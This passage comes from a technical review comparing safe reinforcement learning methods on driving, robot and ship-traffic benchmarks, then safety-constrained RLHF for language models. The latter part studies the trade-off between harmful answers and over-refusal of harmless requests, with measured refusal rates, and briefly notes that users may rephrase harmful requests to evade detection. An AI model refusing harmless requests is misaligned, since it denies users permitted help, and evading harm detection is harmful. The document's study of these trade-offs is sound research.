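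Brahmanage and Kumar also chose between two versions of their method. For driving, they report the version with exact subtraction, which averaged a reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.81. The version with soft budget tracking averaged a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 0.52. They give the reason that the driving simulator is deterministic, which doesn't depend on test scores. Their objection to LSPC's use of a simulator still applies in part to BCRL, since someone had to find out which settings worked. But BCRL needed one choice of settings per group of tasks, rather than a choice among 50 policies on each task.

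BCRL kept every task under the limit, which is still a strong result because CAPS, the only other method that came close, exceeded it on four tasks. On Safety Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, BCRL's reward was only 0.02 and 0.01 higher than that of CAPS, which is too little to rank them with three training runs per task. Its lead was large only on the driving tasks, at 0.69 against 0.38.

### Results under stricter limits

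Zheng and colleagues test each task under a single, stricter limit. LSPC and FISOR ignore the limit, so their cost scores are about 3.4 times higher under the stricter limit than under the standard ones, as in the earlier driving example. Such a method would therefore fail the stricter test if its published cost score were above about 0.29.

By this calculation, LSPC-O would exceed the stricter limit on 13 of its 28 tasks: four driving tasks, six from Safety Gymnasium and three from Bullet-Safety-Gym. FISOR met that limit on all 26 tasks in Zheng and colleagues' own tests. The comparison is a little unfair to LSPC-O, because Koirala and colleagues had loosened its boundary on most of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. If they had been aiming for the stricter limit, they could have kept the boundary tighter and accepted less reward.

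FOCAL, which widens or narrows its region according to the estimated danger, also met the stricter limits on every task that Keswani and colleagues tested, and they report that it earned at least as much reward as its rivals. Their experiment with different spreads includes FOCAL's scores on four tasks for which the LSPC paper reports FISOR's rewards. FOCAL earned more than FISOR on CarGoal1 (0.61 against 0.49), CarRun (0.83 against 0.73) and DroneRun (0.58 against 0.30), and less on AntVelocity (0.81 against 0.89). The two methods use the same kind of feasibility critic, so most of FOCAL's advantage probably comes from how it trains the policy and chooses actions. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only four tasks and the scores come from separate papers.

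Chen and colleagues tested SDGD, their diffusion planner, on all 38 tasks. It met the limit on 36, more than any method they compared it with, and it earned the highest reward of any safe method on 21. BCRL met the limit on all 38 in its own paper. But each count comes from the team that built the method, so a difference of two tasks doesn't show that BCRL is safer than SDGD.

### Recorded ship traffic

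Brahmanage and Kumar's test on recorded ship traffic, described earlier, also included CAPS. The recordings cover about 125,000 voyages by tankers and cargo ships. Every ten seconds, the policy receives the recent movements of its own ship and the ten nearest ones, and chooses a change in position and heading. It earns a reward only when its ship comes within 200 metres of its destination. The table adds CAPS's results and the average speeds, again for the busiest fifth of situations.

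| | Time spent within 555 m of another ship | Trips that reached the destination | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.7 m/s |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.4 m/s |

LSPC and CCAC kept further from other ships, but not because they sailed carefully. CCAC's ships averaged about 42 knots, far faster than any loaded tanker can go. LSPC's ships went almost twice as fast as the captains' and strayed much further from the recorded courses than BCRL's did. A ship can score well on this safety measure by moving away from traffic, even if it is heading for the shore.

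BCRL and CAPS are the only two methods with usable policies, and the test doesn't clearly show which is better. BCRL reached its destination more often, while CAPS spent less time close to other ships. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation across CAPS's three training runs, which was 16 percentage points for arrivals and 5 for close encounters. The test also favours methods that imitate the recorded captains well, since all of those captains reached their destinations.

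### Rankings that survive a change of protocol

LSPC earned more reward than FISOR on the driving tasks regardless of the protocol. Its reward was between 0.72 and 0.74 in all three sets of results, about twice FISOR's 0.36. This lead doesn't require generous cost limits either. The cautious version, LSPC-S, had a low enough cost to pass the stricter test on seven of the nine driving tasks, and it earned more than FISOR on all seven. LSPC also earned more than FISOR on the speed-limit tasks in every set of results.

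FISOR still earned more reward than LSPC on the six car navigation tasks, averaging 0.16. LSPC averaged 0.10 in its own paper and 0.09 in Brahmanage and Kumar's rerun, whether they scored its last policy or its best. FISOR, the stricter method, was also safer, with a lower average cost than LSPC in every group of tasks and every set of results. Whether it earned less reward depended on the task.

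The ranking of BCRL and LSPC changes with the protocol. With the last policy, BCRL stays within the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, while LSPC exceeds it on seven. With the best policy, LSPC gets slightly more reward than BCRL on those tasks at half the cost. But BCRL's driving scores match to two decimals on every task in both comparisons, so BCRL may not have been trained longer or had its best policy selected there. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, LSPC gets slightly more reward with the last policy, but BCRL gets clearly more with the best. Only BCRL's lead in reward on Safety Gymnasium holds in both comparisons.

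A method that takes a cost limit should incur cost up to that limit if doing so earns more reward, so BCRL's higher cost than LSPC's in the best-policy results isn't necessarily a flaw. The difference matters only to a designer who wants fewer violations than the limit allows, and that designer could give BCRL a lower limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar left FISOR out of their comparison, so their results don't show how it ranks against BCRL under the same protocol. For the methods they tested, the last-policy scores are more useful to a designer who has only recorded data. The best-policy scores are relevant to a designer with a simulator accurate enough to choose between policies, who could also use the simulator to tune BCRL.

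## Whether the setting delivers the level of safety asked for

A designer usually knows the safety requirement before training starts, for example at most ten violations per episode. To meet it with an adjustable method, the designer must be able to choose the right setting in advance, and the trained policy must be as safe as that setting implies. LSPC's ε, FISOR's M and SB-TRPO's β don't correspond to any number of violations. A cost limit does, but a trained policy can still exceed it.

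### Choosing ε for LSPC

When Koirala and colleagues raised ε on an easy driving task, LSPC-O's reward and cost both rose, so the benchmark's cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 suited different values of ε. An engineer could plot cost against ε and pick the largest ε that keeps the cost under a given limit. But that requires running the policy at every setting, and the curve for one task is a poor guide to the cost on another. In the main results, with ε = 0.6, a simulated drone had a normalized cost of 0.00 on its running task and 0.60 on its circling task.

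The cost at a given ε also depends on how the decoder was trained. Lowering λ or making the cost critic less pessimistic raised LSPC-O's cost while LSPC-S stayed under the limit, so an engineer who tested only LSPC-S, the cautious version, would have missed the increase.

Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the expected discounted cost can exceed the limit d:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d\ \le\ \frac{2\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{D_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{D_2}{2}}\right)$$

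C_max is the largest cost of a single step. D₁ limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the safe policy that the decoder represents, and D₂ limits the divergence between that safe policy and the best policy that meets the limit. With C_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and both divergences at 0.01, the bound on the excess is about 2,800. The discounted cost can never exceed 100 with these values, so the bound excludes no possible outcome. To guarantee an excess of at most 10, both divergences would have to be about 0.0000001. Two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation are that close only if their average actions differ by at most about 0.05% of that standard deviation.

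The bound doesn't contain ε either, so it can't help a designer choose a value. According to a further theorem, the excess shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but halving it would take about 16 times as much data. The proof has a gap, though. In one line, a scaled estimation error approaches a bell curve with a fixed spread, and in the next, the same quantity approaches zero, which is possible only if the spread is zero. The proof also assumes that training directly reduces the divergence from the best policy, which a program can't measure without already knowing that policy.

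### Cost targets and actual costs

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes a target cost as an input. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested it on fifteen tasks from the DSRL benchmark. On the eight tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons, CDT exceeded the cost budget at every target they tried, down to a fifth of the budget. Its actual cost barely changed with the target, so lowering the target in response to violations would have barely helped.

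BCRL's theorem ties the expected cost to the limit only if the critic's cost predictions are exact. Even then, the limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet a limit of 10 while the worst tenth of its episodes average 100.

A designer who cares about those episodes can limit the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst share q of episodes, it equals

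$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

ν is a cutoff, and the expectation includes only the part of an episode's cost above it. If ten episodes have costs of 1 through 10, the worst fifth have costs of 9 and 10, which average 9.5. Setting ν = 8 in the formula gives 8 + 5 × (1 + 2)/10 = 9.5, and no other cutoff gives less.

The formula lets a program train against the worst episodes without sorting them first. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method of this kind, which adjusts the policy, the cutoff and a Lagrange multiplier together. The multiplier rises while the CVaR is over its limit, just as the ordinary multiplier rises while the mean is over its limit.

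The drawback is that few episodes provide any information about the worst tenth. A 20-episode test has only two such episodes, and during training about nine episodes in ten fall below the cutoff. A designer can avoid this by setting a stricter limit on the mean cost instead. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, so a mean of 1 guarantees a worst-tenth average of at most 10. This may reduce reward more than limiting the CVaR directly.

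### Adjusting the setting during training

If nobody can calculate the right setting, the program can search for it. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a policy that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. A plan that looks safe in the model may be dangerous in reality, so their method, CAP, adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

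$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c_t+\kappa\,u_t\big)\Big]\le d$$

Here u_t measures the model's uncertainty at step t, and κ is the weight on that uncertainty. A plan with a predicted cost of 6 and a total uncertainty of 4 has a penalized cost of 10 when κ = 1, which just meets a limit of 10. When κ = 2, its penalized cost is 14, so CAP rejects it.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to keep every policy safe throughout training, with high probability. It is so large in practice that there may be no policy left to choose. They therefore start from a rough value of κ and correct it after each episode, using the measured cost C_k:

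$$\kappa_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \kappa_k+\alpha\,(C_k-d)\big\}$$

This has the same form as the update for a Lagrange multiplier, but κ multiplies the uncertainty instead of the cost. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks even if κ stays the same.

In a test on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, the adaptive version never exceeded the limit during training and came close to the best possible reward. Versions with a fixed κ met the limit on average, but the same value was too low for some grids and too high for others. So a designer would have had trouble choosing κ in advance, even for small variations of one task.

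CAP also kept a simulated running robot within its speed limit in all but about 2 of 100 training episodes. A Lagrangian method took ten times as many steps to reach a similar reward and exceeded the limit in 108 of its 1,000 episodes.

One car-racing task allowed no skids. When the limit is zero, CAP's rule can never lower κ, just as a Lagrange multiplier can never fall. CAP still learned to drive, with an average cost of 0.4 at the end, but 93 of its 200 training episodes contained a violation.

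The correction needs the true cost of each new policy, which only a live trial can provide. Later automatic adjustments also need live trials. For example, the shield by Kwon and colleagues widens its margin after recent prediction errors. An offline method has no such feedback until the policy is in use.

### Certifying the data instead of the policy

Haroon and Fleming's guarantee requires no trials, but it covers the training data rather than the policy. Their method uses comparisons that indicate only which short clip is safer, along with 200 yes-or-no judgments on whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget, so it doesn't need a cost for every recorded step. In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied these answers, so the method has not yet been tested with human mistakes.

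The procedure, certified safety curation, has four steps:

1. Train a network to score states so that the safer clip in each comparison tends to have the higher total.
2. Score every recorded episode by the average score of its states.
3. Find a cutoff above which, according to the 200 judgments, at most a share α of the episodes are unsafe.
4. Train a policy to imitate the episodes above the cutoff.

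Haroon and Fleming select whole episodes because reweighting single actions can fail even with perfect scores. In their example, a robot passes through a fixed series of states and takes a safe or an unsafe action in each. A fifth of the recorded episodes come from an expert who always acts safely, and in the rest each action is safe with probability 0.7, so 76% of all actions are safe. If training gives safe actions 20 times the weight of unsafe ones, the policy acts safely 98.4% of the time, but it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 21% of the time and almost never gets through 1,000. Imitating only the episodes without violations gives a policy that is always safe. FISOR's zero weights would also give a safe policy in this example, provided its critic recognized every unsafe action.

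### When the procedure refuses

The main experiments use α = 25% and allow a 10% chance of a false certificate. The procedure first tests the top 15% of episodes by score, then loosens the cutoff until a test fails. If the first test fails, it falls back on a cautious selection, which it labels as uncertified.

A made-up example shows how demanding the test is. In a dataset of 2,000 recorded episodes, the top 15% is 300, and about 30 of the 200 judged episodes will be among them. If just over 25% of the 300 were unsafe, the sample of 30 would contain seven or eight unsafe episodes on average, with a less than 10% chance of containing four or fewer. The procedure therefore issues a certificate only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. A selection in which 20% of the episodes are unsafe meets the target but would pass only about a quarter of the time.

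The same arithmetic explains why the procedure certified nothing when Haroon and Fleming set α to 5%. A selection with an unsafe rate just over 5% would still produce 30 safe episodes about 18% of the time, so even a sample with no unsafe episodes isn't strong enough evidence. More judgments would help. On one navigation task, 200 judgments gave a 66% chance of a certificate, and 360 would raise it to 90%. But if more than 25% of even the top-scoring episodes are unsafe, the chance stays at or below 10% however many judgments the designer collects.

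The 10% is the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. On a task with a four-legged robot, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every one of those certificates was false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of issuing a certificate alongside the certificate.

### What the certificate implies for the policy

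The policies stayed within the cost budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks. These included all four tasks for which the procedure issued a certificate and eight of the eleven for which it did not. The table gives the average cost per episode on six of the tasks.

| Task | Budget | Imitating all episodes | Imitating all safe episodes | Certified safety curation | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
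| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 77 | 21 | 21 | No |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 37 | 59 | No |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 67 | 33 | 28 | No |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 159 | 44 | 87 | No |

On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well within the 25% target, but the policy's cost was almost three times the budget. Policies that imitated only safe episodes also exceeded the budget on Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2. One reason is that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish an episode with a cost of 19 from one with a cost of 0 when the budget is 20. A policy that imitates many borderline episodes has little room for error.

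How safe a policy is at a given α also depends on the method used to train it. When Haroon and Fleming trained CDT on selections certified at 25%, it met the budget in all 36 runs. These included runs on two navigation tasks where CDT had exceeded the budget by nearly half when trained on the full data. With selections certified at 40%, CDT exceeded the budget on every navigation task for at least one selection, while plain imitation stayed within it for 22 of 24 selections. Plain imitation averages over the data, so a minority of unsafe episodes has limited influence. CDT favours behaviour that led to high rewards, which the unsafe episodes may contain.

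Haroon and Fleming also ran the finished policies and counted how many episodes exceeded the budget. Across the fifteen tasks, they put the upper bound on that share at 22.4% for their own selections, 24.3% for imitating only safe episodes, and 62.7% for imitating all episodes. The three tasks whose average exceeded the budget account for some of the 22.4%, but a designer who needs almost every episode to stay within budget would have to check each policy separately.

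### One setting for 38 tasks

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one value chosen in advance can work across the whole benchmark. The method learns from ten safe episodes, ten high-reward episodes and a larger unlabelled set. A classifier scores how closely each recorded state-action pair resembles the safe examples, and the method favours high-reward behaviour that scores above a cutoff. The designer sets the cutoff through a rejection rate, the share of safe examples that may fall below it. At 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 steps in ten long safe episodes would fall below the cutoff.

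DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks with the rate fixed at 1%. Seo and colleagues also tried five other rates, from 0.1% to 20%, and picked the best for each task after seeing the test results. This raises the count to 36, according to their task scores. On one driving task, the better rate cut the normalized cost from 1.76 to 0.85 without reducing the reward, but a designer with only recorded data couldn't have known which rate to pick. None of the six rates was safe on two of the three tasks in which a car drives in a circle.

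FISOR, which had access to the true costs, met the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks in the same tests. On one of the other four, its cost was nearly four times the limit.

Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal version of DexDICE never enters the unsafe region. The guarantee holds only if the rejection rate is higher than the share of safe examples that the classifier can't clearly tell from unsafe ones, and the designer doesn't know that share. The guarantee also doesn't cover the trained policy, which draws its actions from a bell curve and so gives every action some probability. In a test with a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. This is encouraging, but a robot with a 25% chance of coming too close in each trial would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean trials.

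The results also depend on which episodes count as safe, a limitation that Seo and colleagues list. They labelled the benchmark's episodes using thresholds on total cost and reward, and tested how sensitive the results were to those thresholds. The proof assumes that every action in the safe examples is safe, but with a cost threshold of 20, an episode with 19 violations counts as safe and its unsafe actions become examples of safe behaviour. A lower threshold would remove many of those actions but leave fewer safe episodes that earn a high reward. On one navigation task, only 2% of the recorded episodes were both safe and high-reward even at the thresholds they used. In separate tests on six tasks, DexDICE had trouble when it had only two safe episodes to learn from, or when no more than 5% of its high-reward examples were safe.

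## The same choice in training language models

Developers of language models also have to choose a level of caution. A model that helps with every request will help with harmful ones, such as planning a cyberattack. If training punishes harmful answers too heavily, the model starts refusing harmless requests too. A language model can refuse almost any request, and a refusal usually counts as safe, so the model rarely ends up like the car 30 m from the obstacle, which can no longer avoid a violation.

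Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. It usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

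If y₁ scores 2 points higher, people should prefer it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which is the policy, to write high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it close to the original model so its writing doesn't get worse.

### Safe RLHF

A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful, then rank the answers separately by helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other more often than when they gave a single overall ranking.

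The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a cost model. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers, because training pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a hard constraint that every answer to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and trained the model with a Lagrange multiplier. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

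A negative limit is possible only because safe answers have negative costs, unlike safe steps in the control tasks. Nine safe answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9, so even an average cost of zero allows harmful answers. An advantage of negative costs is that the multiplier can fall again even when the limit is zero.

It is also hard to say how much harm a limit of −3 allows, because the limit applies to the average cost, not to the rate of harmful answers. Under the formula used to train the cost model, a cost of −3 means a roughly 5% chance that a crowdworker would call the answer harmful. But if half the answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of −6, the average cost is still −3, while the average chance is about 25%. This calculation is not in the paper.

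Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer its answer about 89% of the time.

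The increase in helpfulness doesn't show that caution didn't reduce helpfulness, because the training also rewarded it. The comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

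### Safety with a stated confidence

Safe RLHF aims for a cost limit but doesn't check whether the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add such a check in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, has two settings for caution, the cost limit d and the highest acceptable probability δ of returning a model that exceeds it.

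During training, HC-RLHF adds a margin to the average cost:

$$\text{mean}(C) + K(\delta)\cdot \text{sd}(C) \ \le\ d$$

Here sd is the standard deviation, and K grows as δ shrinks. The trained model then answers prompts set aside for testing, and the program calculates an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds d, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of the trained model, and the developer can keep using the old model.

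Suppose d = 0 and δ = 0.1, and the test answers have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 400, the bound is about +0.12 and the same model fails, because the smaller test gives too little evidence that it is safe.

In 30 trials with these settings, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If its true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%, so the result supports the stated confidence. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, with one trial each. HC-RLHF stayed within all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

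The extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful for 55 and less helpful for 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless for 46 and less harmless for 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

The guarantee covers only the average predicted cost on prompts like those in training, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They also train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, subtracting 5 from the cost of every answer leaves every comparison unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero lies. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't show that most answers are harmless.

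An average can also hide a few very harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. Its method, RAD, compares the two models' least harmful answers, their median answers, their most harmful answers and so on, and requires the improvements to add up to a set level. The designer chooses how much weight each part of the distribution gets. Putting the weight on the most harmful answers makes the method sensitive to conditional value at risk, which might suit a medical assistant.

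These weights matter because the total includes only reductions in cost. If the cost falls by 2 for 90% of answers and rises by 15 for the other 10%, the total is 1.8 with equal weights but zero with all the weight on the highest-cost tenth. In the experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and was competitive in helpfulness.

### A budget enforced while the model writes

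Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, come closer to a hard constraint. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the trained model unchanged and controls what the model writes. Each answer has a safety budget, 10 in the experiments, from which InferenceGuard subtracts the cost of each token (a word or part of a word). The method is meant to keep every answer within the budget with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues list this as a separate formulation from a limit on expected total cost.

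Exact subtraction can fail when an action has random consequences, as in the earlier example with a budget of 7. This problem doesn't arise in a language model, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. Ji and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal under an infinite penalty for using up the budget, and its expected penalty is finite, then it is safe with probability 1.

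The program approximates that policy by searching. It generates 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each, penalizes any that have used up the budget or that a critic predicts will do so, and extends the best quarter. If none are acceptable, it tries again while avoiding the tokens it used in failed attempts. If the last permitted attempt also fails, it continues anyway, so an answer can still exceed the budget.

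The table compares InferenceGuard with an ordinary search, which also tracks the budget but doesn't learn from failed attempts, and with a version of ARGS that uses the cost model. ARGS chooses one token at a time.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 29% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | 82% | 78 |
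| Alpaca-7B | Search with budget | 8.29 | 59% | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 6.81 | 91% | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | None | 5.83 | 76% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Search with budget | 10.31 | 97% | 39 |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard kept far more of Alpaca-7B's answers within the budget than the ordinary search did, but earned less reward. With Beaver-v3, which had already been trained for safety, it was still safer than the ordinary search and earned almost as much reward. InferenceGuard earned more reward than the unassisted models because it also searches for helpful answers, but each answer took at least 30 times as long.

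Even so, 9% of its Alpaca-7B answers exceeded the budget, so the proof of near-certain safety doesn't hold for the practical search. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but the cost model gives safe text negative scores. If the program uses those scores unchanged, harmless sentences increase the budget left for harmful ones later.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but it balances reward against cost with a Lagrangian method instead of tracking a budget.

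### A separate limit on refusals

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF have no limit on refusals and rely on the helpfulness reward to discourage them. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets two limits for a model that reads images and text, which may help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. An operator can understand these percentages more easily than a cost limit of −3. Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier, and another language model estimates the probability that each answer is harmful or a refusal.

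The harm limit had no useful effect at first because GRPO, the training algorithm, rescales rewards. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have estimated harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. With a multiplier of 0, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. With a multiplier of 4, they are 0 and −2. The gap is five times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the training signal is the same.

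Han fixed this by scaling the reward and the penalty separately. On 1,037 adversarial test prompts, the trained model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without limits. The improvement was small because the scoring model overestimated refusals, putting their average probability at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With this 16-point overestimate, the model could meet the 10% limit only if its true refusal rate were −6%. The multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, even though it already refused hardly any harmless requests.

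Han then used 200 labelled answers per question to correct the scores, which reduced harmful answers to 4.8%. The refusal rate on 100 harmless test requests was 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for ordinary GRPO. Han also reports a refusal rate of at most 2% on a set of 400.

Even with calibrated scores, the limit doesn't predict the harm rate on new prompts. In one comparison, harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% in testing. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks that Han did not use in training, the corrected method with a 10% limit gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 28.9% for ordinary GRPO.

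*Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces average rates with a constraint for each training prompt. The probability of refusing must be high for every unsafe prompt and low for every safe one. This is stricter than an average, but it doesn't ensure the same behavior on new prompts. In early experiments on one dataset, the constraints failed to generalize, so the researchers switched to a larger dataset. They also identified refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently.

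*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a minimum level of helpfulness instead. In its simulation, the policy had to achieve 70% of the available improvement in predicted helpfulness. The paper warns that this minimum depends on the learned reward model and is not externally calibrated.

### When the cost is learned from human judgements

In the control benchmarks, a simulator calculates the true cost, but for a language model, a network trained on human judgements predicts it. A predicted cost of zero therefore doesn't mean zero harm. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or harmful. That is accurate enough to improve a model that gives harmful answers half the time, but not to confirm a harm rate of 2%. Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers harmful, while Ji and colleagues, using a learned cost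 model, found that 24% exceeded their cost budget. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different prompts and standards.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, measured the effect of learned costs on robot tasks, where the true cost is known. They trained one policy with Safe RLHF's cost-learning method, another with their own method, PbCRL, and a third with access to the true costs. The table gives each policy's true average cost.

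| Task | Cost limit | True costs | Safe RLHF's cost learning | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With Safe RLHF's cost learning, the policy exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, even though it appeared to meet the learned constraint. Li and colleagues attribute this to a few episodes with very high costs, which occur because a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards. A comparison shows which episode was worse but not by how much, so the learned costs are too low for the worst episodes, which makes the average too low.

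PbCRL corrects this with a margin δ (unrelated to HC-RLHF's δ). Training pushes the predicted cost of unsafe episodes above δ instead of just above zero, which raises the predicted average, so δ in effect also sets how cautious the policy is. On the Goal and Push tasks, δ = 1 worked best and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. During policy training, PbCRL also adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe episodes closer to the share that people label unsafe. PbCRL earned slightly less reward than Safe RLHF's cost learning on Goal and Button, and about a fifth less on Push.

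Li and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with both methods and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers. PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness and 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. The average predicted costs were almost identical, at −3.03 and −2.97, so the cost model's predictions barely reflected the difference in harmlessness that the judge found. This test can't show whether either model met its safety requirement, because there is no true cost to compare with the predictions.

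PbCRL also assumes that human judgements are consistent and error-free, but Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows for this noise with cautious estimates of how far the model is from each safety limit. It also requires every version of the model used during training to stay within the limits, whereas Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF do not require this of intermediate versions.
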